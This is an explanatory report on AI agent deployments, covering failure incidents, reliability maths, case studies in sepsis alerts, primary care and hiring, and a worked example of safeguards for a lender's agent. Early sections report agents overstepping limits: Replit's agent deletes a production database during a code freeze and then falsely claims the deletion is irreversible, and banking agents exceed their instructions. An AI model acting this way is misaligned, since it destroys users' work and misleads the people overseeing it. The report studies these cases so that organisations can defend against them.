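Replit lets people build software by telling an AI agent what they want. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing it for SaaStr, his community for software businesses. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). The agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025), which relied largely on Lemkin's own posts.

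The agent deleted the database while the system was under a "code and action freeze", so the freeze evidently hadn't taken away its ability to do so. Telling an agent not to delete anything only makes deletion less likely, whereas removing its permission to delete rules it out.

The agent then falsely told Lemkin that the deletion was irreversible. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that also reverses database changes. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got his data back, according to Vanlightly. This second error could have been worse than the first, because a user who believed the agent might have spent weeks rebuilding the database by hand.

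Much of the coverage focused on the agent's apparent confession. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the agent as admitting to "a catastrophic error in judgment". Like the reasons models gave for refusing loans, this explanation may be unrelated to the actual cause. A log of the agent's commands and permissions would be better evidence of what went wrong.

### Incidents in 2026

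A similar deletion happened nine months later. On 25 April 2026, Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, posted that an AI agent had wiped three months of customer data in nine seconds. He blamed the coding tool Cursor and Anthropic's model Claude Opus, among others. Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* that many people online blamed Crane. This agent also apologized, according to Mallett (2026) in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*.

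Whoever was at fault, nobody can read, understand and stop a command within nine seconds, so a human check on a deletion only works if the agent has to wait for approval.

An agent also reportedly deleted the finished season of a television show weeks before its release, after someone gave it access to the production server. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware) puts the loss at months of work in its headline.

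In finance, the best-documented incidents of 2026 involve agents that work for customers rather than banks. In October, CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported that banks had detected personal AI agents inside customers' accounts. Customers had generally given the agents their login details, but some agents appeared to go beyond their instructions, according to EconoTimes' *Axios Reports AI Agents Reached U.S. Bank Accounts, Sometimes Beyond Instructions* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* reports that some agents attempted transactions that the banks' policies forbid.

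Suppose a customer asks an agent to pay an electrician $150, and it sends $1,500. The bank receives the right password and a valid payment, so it can't easily tell that the customer didn't intend to send that amount. Large banks responded by letting outside agents view accounts but not move money on their own, according to *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (PYMNTS, 2026). *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) reports that major banks warned customers in November that they could be financially responsible for their agents' mistakes. Hello Digit promised to cover the fees its software caused, but someone who gives an agent a password may have no such promise from anyone.

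Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. Cyera sells security software for AI systems, so it benefits if the problem looks large. A count of cases also doesn't give a failure rate.

None of these 2026 incidents comes from a hospital or a recruiter, but that is weak evidence that agents are safer there. A company notices quickly when its database is gone, but if an agent wrongly cancels a patient's referral, the record may look as though the patient never booked.

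### Why long tasks fail more often

An agent often has to get many steps right in a row. If the steps are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. For twenty steps at 98% each, that is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

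To finish 98% of twenty-step tasks correctly, the agent can therefore get only about one step in a thousand wrong.

Steps in the same task are rarely independent, though. Suppose an agent processes loan applications in twenty steps, and the only problem is unreadable scans, which ruin every step for 2% of applications. Each step succeeds 98% of the time, and so does the whole task. Suppose instead that nineteen steps never fail and the twentieth, reading a handwritten form, fails 40% of the time. The average is still 98% per step, but only 60% of applications come out right.

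An agent that averages 98% accuracy per step could therefore complete anywhere from 60% to 98% of its tasks correctly. A vendor that quotes only accuracy per step hasn't told the lender how many complete applications the agent gets right, which is what the lender most needs to know.

The number of failed tasks also doesn't measure how much harm the failures cause. If the agent miscopies an applicant's income at step two, it may carry out the other nineteen steps correctly and still send a refusal based on the wrong income.

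### When checking and retrying help

Errors matter less if something catches them before they take effect. Let c be the share of errors that a check catches, and r the chance that a second attempt then succeeds. With one retry, the success rate per step becomes

p + (1 − p)cr.

If each step in a twenty-step task succeeds 98% of the time, the whole task succeeds 67% of the time. If a check catches 90% of errors and second attempts also succeed 98% of the time, each step's success rate rises to 99.8% and the whole task's to 95%. But if the cause of the first error is still there, the second attempt may fail too. If second attempts succeed only half the time, 80% of tasks succeed. If they never succeed, the check can still prevent harm by stopping the task and passing it to a person, though reviewers who rarely see errors tend to stop looking for them.

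Software can safely retry a draft, but not always an action. Suppose an agent sends a payment and the connection drops before the bank confirms it. If the payment went through, trying again pays the bill twice. Programmers usually prevent this by giving each payment a unique number, so the bank can ignore a duplicate.

### Testing the same question repeatedly

Retrying helps more when a model's errors are random than when it repeats the same ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best recent evidence. Google researchers tested 18 models on 544 questions meant to be easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four, each containing an original and three close variants.

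Every model answered every question six times. The researchers then calculated the chance that four of those answers, chosen at random, would include at least one correct answer, and the chance that all four would be correct. If a model got five out of six right, any four answers must include a correct one, so the first figure is 100%. But only five of the 15 possible sets of four leave out the wrong answer, so the second is 33%.

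The table includes a leading model from each of three developers and a cheaper one from Google. For the last column, a model had to answer all four questions in a group correctly on all four tries, 16 answers in total.

| Model | Single try correct | At least one of four tries correct | All four tries correct | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
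| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but got all 16 answers right in only 85.8% of groups on average. Much of that drop comes from having 16 chances to fail instead of one.

More surprisingly, retrying would barely help GPT-6.2 Astra. It failed 2.2% of the questions on a single try, and would still have failed 2.1% with four tries and a perfect judge to pick out a correct answer. If its tries had been independent, it would have failed all four on only about one in four million questions. Instead, when it got a question wrong, it almost always got it wrong on every try. Retrying would help the cheaper model much more, cutting its failures from 31.3% to 16.4%.

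Errors on different questions were closer to independent, even when the questions were close variants. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 93.8% of questions correctly four times in a row. If its failures on the four questions in a group were independent, it would get all 16 answers right for 77.4% of groups, not far below the actual 80.5%. So for a business whose agent handles many different steps, the multiplication in the previous example may be a reasonable first guess, but it may not be reasonable to assume that a retry will fix each error.

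Checking with a second company's model won't necessarily help either, because different models can fail on the same question. In one group of four spatial questions, 15 of 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three caused few problems. More reasoning time also has limits. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score for all 16 answers from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.

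### What the test means for a business

These percentages are not failure rates for business tasks. The researchers kept only questions that at least one of a panel of mostly older models had failed, so the test is deliberately harder for models than a sample of everyday requests. About 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, which matter more to a lender whose agent reads scanned payslips than to one whose agent works with typed text. The models also answered without tools, whereas a business agent could look up a record or run a calculation, and could make new mistakes while doing so.

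The test also doesn't show that agents are less reliable than employees. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on a single try, a lower score than those of the leading models. Kelly and colleagues didn't ask people the same question repeatedly or give them the variants, so there is no human figure to compare with the 92.4%.

The scoring also treats a refusal to answer the same as a wrong answer. This makes sense for simple, harmless questions, but a bank would much rather have an agent stop and ask than send money to the wrong account. A business comparing agents should count refusals and wrong answers separately.

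The test does show why one successful demonstration is weak evidence. A buyer can use the same method by running each of its own cases several times with small changes, such as a different name or document order, and counting how often every run is right. Kelly and colleagues cite research in which agents' consistency improved more slowly than their accuracy, so a vendor's newer model may score higher without being proportionately more dependable. The number of cases also matters, because an agent that completes 300 independent test tasks without an error could still have a true failure rate of about 1%. At 10,000 tasks a month, that would mean 100 wrong payments, messages or records each month.

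## Deployments that worked, and the checks they used

A list of failures can't show which practices cause them. Even if every hospital with a bad sepsis alert had skipped local testing, hospitals with good alerts might have skipped it too. A sepsis alert, a tool for primary care clinics and an AI job interviewer had better results, and they provide some comparison with the failures.

### The TREWS sepsis alert

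Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) to detect sepsis, using five years of records from three hospitals. Bayesian Health now sells it. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports the system's results at five hospitals over two years. TREWS screened 469,419 patient encounters, generated 31,591 alerts and had a sensitivity of 82%. Staff recorded an assessment for 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those.

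TREWS produced about seven alerts for every 100 encounters. The first version of Epic's model flagged 18 of every 100 hospitalisations at Michigan and caught only a third of the sepsis cases, though the comparison is rough because the hospitals and the definitions of sepsis differed. After feedback from staff, the version of TREWS at one hospital waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting, which gave staff somewhat less warning but was meant to avoid false alarms.

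The main study of patient outcomes, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2022, compared sepsis patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with those whose alert was not confirmed in that time. After adjustment for severity of illness, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower in the first group. Among patients whom TREWS also flagged as high risk, it was 4.5 points lower, according to Medical Xpress (2022), which adds that several of the researchers had financial ties to Bayesian Health.

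Because the study was not a randomised trial, its results link fast responses to survival but are weaker evidence that the alert itself saved lives. Clinicians may have been quickest to confirm sepsis in patients whose illness was easiest to recognise and treat, or on wards with more staff. A randomised trial of a different alert in Thailand provides some support. In that trial, 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group got antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under usual care, according to *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*. Only three of the 11 studies in that review measured what happened after an alert went live.

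Cleveland Clinic (2025) piloted Bayesian Health's sepsis software, had it in 13 hospitals by September 2025 and announced plans to add more. The clinic has invested in the company (Healthcare Brew, *Bayesian Health gets FDA clearance for sepsis monitor*), so its decision to expand is not independent evidence that the software works. The FDA cleared the product on 30 April 2026. Clearance means the agency considered it substantially equivalent to an existing device, but does not show that the alert reduces deaths.

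*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* attributes much of the contrast between TREWS and Epic's model to the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped design TREWS from the start. But the commentary acknowledges that the two systems also differed in training data, targets and hospital support. A hospital that copied only the collaboration with staff might not get the same results.

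### Penda Health's AI Consult

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete an internship. Penda's AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their work during the visit. When a clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis, the model reviews it and rates it green, yellow or red. A red rating opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge, but they can keep their decision.

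*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda introduced its decision support tool. An early version, in February 2024, gave advice only on request. Penda's quality team audited 100 random cases and found no harmful advice. Other reviewers later found some, so the small internal audit was weak reassurance. Clinicians used the early version in only about 60% of visits, so Penda rebuilt the tool to run automatically.

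In January 2025, Penda randomly gave the new version to half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, it ran silently and logged the warnings they would have seen. By comparing the two groups, Penda noticed within a month that clinicians with the tool left a red warning unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as clinicians who could not see the warnings.

Penda found that the tool had slowed because so many clinicians were using it at once. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine, too late for the advice to help. Penda made the software faster, coached clinicians to write notes during the visit, appointed a colleague at each clinic to help others, and told clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning fell to 20%, but stayed at 40% in the other group.

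Physicians who did not know which group a visit came from then rated 5,666 records for errors.

| Reduction in errors with AI Consult | First month | After coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Ordering tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

The first month's reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors could be due to chance. The later reductions probably were not, but coaching may not explain all of them, because Penda was also fixing the software and clinicians were getting used to it. The raters saw only the records, so the tool could look better than it is if it prompted clinicians to write fuller notes. OpenAI funded the study, and some of its employees co-wrote the paper.

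The Gates Foundation then funded a randomised trial of the tool's effect on patients' health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* that the trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher.

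The trial could reliably detect only a large effect, such as a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. Detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients. One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch an infant's possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. A few such cases could matter greatly to the families without changing the trial's result.

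Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes and more appropriate treatment plans. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases. The trial added no incentives to use the advice. More coaching might have helped patients, though the trial did not test this.

### AI interviewers in the Philippines

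*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment at PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service workers in the Philippines for large US and European companies. Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 67,056 applications to an interview with a recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent followed the recruiters' interview guide and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. (EU law has required this disclosure to job candidates since August, according to The Next Web's *Fireflies launches Voice Agents for screening, sales and support calls*.) Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a separate test of language and analytical skills.

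Recruiters made offers to 9.73% of applicants assigned to the AI and 8.70% of those assigned to a person. Applicants assigned to the AI were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. Among people who accepted an offer, those assigned to the AI were 6% more likely to still be employed after a month, which suggests that the AI did not merely make weak applicants look better. Jabarian and Henkel's 2026 revision of *Voice AI in Firms* adds that the AI group's hires were no less productive.

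The AI interviews in this experiment also had drawbacks. About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to a machine, and 7% of the interviews had technical problems. Successful applicants interviewed by the AI started work a median of 22 days after applying, compared with 19 days for those interviewed by people, because recruiters took longer to review the AI's interviews. In a separate hiring experiment, *Better Together* (2025), only 1,108 of the 4,323 applicants invited to an AI interview completed it.

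The University of Chicago, Google Cloud's research programme and a Swiss science foundation funded Jabarian. PSG supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the experiment.

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cautions that results from one company's entry-level jobs in one country can't show how the agent would work elsewhere. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian says that current voice agents are probably best for conducting large numbers of structured interviews. A higher average offer rate also doesn't rule out harm to a smaller group, such as people whose accents the agent understands poorly.

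The result does not automatically carry over to lending either. Jabarian and Henkel cite experiments by Choi and colleagues in which AI callers were less effective than people at collecting debts.

PSG had two checks that many of the failed deployments lacked. The test scores gave its recruiters evidence that didn't come from the AI, whereas Cigna's doctors reportedly had no time to read a patient's file. PSG also kept interviewing some applicants the old way, so it could tell whether the new way was better.

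### An agent for hardship requests

Suppose a lender receives 2,000 requests a month from borrowers who have lost income and want to pause their loan payments, and its staff take two weeks to answer each one. The lender is considering an AI agent that would read each request, check the borrower's account and documents, and grant a pause if the borrower qualifies.

The lender first has to choose the target. It wants to know whether a borrower's income has dropped temporarily and whether they can pay in the meantime, so it writes down what would count as evidence of each. An agent trained to copy past approvals would repeat the staff's mistakes. Later repayment is also a poor target, because some borrowers would have repaid without a pause. The care-management study is good evidence that changing a target changes who gets help, but not that it improves anyone's health.

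The lender then tests the agent on 500 of its own past requests. Two experienced employees judge each request without seeing the original decision. Suppose the agent gets 40 wrong, an error rate of 8%, but 28 of those errors come from the 60 self-employed borrowers. Its error rate is 47% for self-employed borrowers and less than 3% for the others, so the lender has its staff handle requests from self-employed borrowers. External validations of Epic's model show that local tests can find serious weaknesses, but not that hospitals that tested the model harmed fewer patients. Still, finding an error probably makes it easier to prevent.

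The next step is a silent trial, in which the agent processes every new request but only the staff's decisions count. This tests the agent on current requests at full volume. Penda noticed its tool's slowness only after clinicians started using it, and a silent trial with every clinician's records might have exposed the problem sooner. However, a silent trial can't show how people will react to a system, so it could not have shown Penda that clinicians would ignore good warnings. Borrowers are safe from the agent's mistakes during the trial, but any protection afterwards depends on the lender fixing the problems it finds.

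The lender now gives the agent 5% of requests, chosen at random, or about 100 a month. If the agent makes a harmful mistake in 4% of cases, it harms about four borrowers a month, compared with 80 if it handled every request. Because the requests are chosen at random, the lender can also compare the agent fairly with staff. But a small release can miss rare faults. A fault that affects 1% of requests has a 37% chance of not appearing in the first 100. Penda's rollout and the interview experiment show that random assignment can measure a system's effects. Neither compared a gradual release with an immediate one, so the case for starting small is based on the calculation above.

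The lender also limits what the agent can do. It can pause payments for up to three months, worth no more than $1,500 in total. It can't refuse anyone, change an interest rate or take a payment. If it can't approve a request, it passes the request to an employee, along with the borrower's own documents. The account system enforces these limits whatever the agent's instructions are. It also accepts no more than 50 pauses a day, so the agent can defer at most $75,000 in payments each day.

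The argument for such limits rests mostly on logic, though the agents that deleted databases show what can happen without them. Limits don't prevent mistakes within the permitted range. The agent could still pause a loan for someone who didn't need it, and that borrower might owe extra interest.

### How many decisions a fairness check needs

The lender monitors each loan product separately, because adding products together can hide a disparity, as it did with the jobs that pymetrics screened. It compares how often the agent approves requests from different groups without passing them to staff. Suppose the agent approves 50% of requests from one group and 40% from another, an impact ratio of 0.8. The number of decisions needed in each group is approximately

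n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no gap, and the 0.84 gives the lender an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. Here, n = 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 decisions in each group.

Smaller gaps take many more decisions to detect.

| Approval rates | Impact ratio | Decisions needed in each group |
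|---|---|---|
| 50% and 35% | 0.7 | 167 |
| 50% and 40% | 0.8 | 385 |
| 50% and 45% | 0.9 | 1,561 |

Groups are rarely the same size. If one group makes 10% of the requests, the lender needs about 210 decisions from that group and 1,890 from the other. The silent trial, in which the agent processes all 2,000 monthly requests, would supply enough in just over a month, while the 5% release would take 21 months. The lender should therefore check for disparities during the silent trial. If it has four equally popular loan products and wants to check each one, the trial has to last more than four months.

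Even then, the lender would miss one in five real gaps of this size. Checking every month can also produce false alarms. If there is no gap and the monthly tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. One alarm is therefore a reason to examine the cases, but not proof of a disparity.

The research on pymetrics's models doesn't show that measuring disparities prevents them, since somebody has to act on the results. At Penda, the share of visits with an unresolved red warning fell by about half after managers began tracking it and coaching clinicians, which is some evidence that acting on measurements works.

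### Appeals and stopping

Borrowers who disagree with a decision can ask for a review by an employee who wasn't involved in it. The high reversal rate in Medicare Advantage suggests that appeals help those who use them. But most people there never appealed, so the lender also checks a random sample of uncontested decisions.

The lender writes a stopping rule before the release, because managers who have already announced a project may be reluctant to halt it. The lender stops the agent immediately if it acts outside its permissions or makes six wrong decisions among its first 100. The error limit will seldom stop a good agent, since one that is wrong 2% of the time has less than a 2% chance of reaching six errors. That chance rises to 38% for an agent that is wrong 5% of the time and 94% for one that is wrong 10% of the time. Because an agent with a 5% error rate would probably pass, the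 lender has to keep counting errors after the first 100 decisions.

The Penda trial had an independent safety board, which reviewed the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the trial. The trial ran to its planned end, so the claim that stopping a system early prevents harm rests on reasoning, not on evidence from this trial.

### Current guidance

In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their 15-year-old main guidance on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is aimed mostly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. The guidance therefore covers a conventional model that predicts default but not the hardship agent, even though the agent can change a customer's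 account. Consumer protection and discrimination laws still apply to both.

KPMG (2026) reported in April that the regulators planned to ask for information about generative and agentic AI. It added that they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but will if poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or a violation of law.

The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, published guidance with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. It covers monitoring AI tools in use, assessing them for bias and reporting safety problems confidentially. The AI Risk Management Framework, first published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in January 2023, is voluntary and applies to any industry. It divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks, but each organisation decides how much risk is acceptable, so a lender that follows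 it would still have to choose its own stopping rule.

### Costs and delay

Running a model can be cheap. In the Penda trial, GPT-4o cost about $0.04 per patient, less than the $0.15 saved on antibiotics, but the $0.04 excludes staff time and maintenance. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that an interview in the Philippines costs $2.48 with a recruiter and $1.30 with a low-priced AI service. With an assumed set-up cost of $10,000, the AI would pay for itself after 8,475 interviews. It would never pay for itself at $3.03 per interview, the highest AI price they considered.

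Most of the lender's checking costs are for people's time. If the two reviewers each spend 15 minutes on each of the 500 past requests, the review takes 250 hours and costs $12,500 at $50 an hour. If staff also spend 50 hours a month examining disagreements during a four-month silent trial, that adds $10,000. The total is $22,500, or less than $1 for each of the 24,000 requests the lender receives in a year.

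These checks are harder for a small lender that gets 50 requests a month. A review of 500 past requests would need every request from ten months, and if 10% came from the smaller group, collecting 210 decisions from that group would take three and a half years. The lender would have to combine its data with other lenders' or rely more on the vendor's evidence, and either could hide a problem that affects only its own borrowers.

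Checks also delay systems that work. While the hardship agent runs silently, borrowers still wait two weeks for an answer. If 5% of them miss a payment while waiting and pay a $35 fee, each month of testing costs borrowers $3,500. Delays can be far more serious in medicine, where each hour of delay in treating sepsis can reduce survival by 8%, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*. The FDA took almost 14 months to clear Bayesian's product, from March 2025 to April 2026, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026), though Cleveland Clinic was already using the company's software during that time.

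This objection is strongest when a system is ready to use, which is hard to know without testing it. If Penda had given AI Consult to everyone and stopped measuring, it might have kept a tool whose most serious warnings clinicians mostly ignored. Testing can also dispel unwarranted doubts about a useful system. Before they knew the results, 61% of PSG's recruiters expected the AI to conduct worse interviews than they did.

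The objection is a reason not to apply every check to every task. The lender could quickly let its agent remind borrowers about missing documents, because an unnecessary reminder does little harm and is easy to correct. Meanwhile, the lender could keep testing the agent's decisions about pausing payments.
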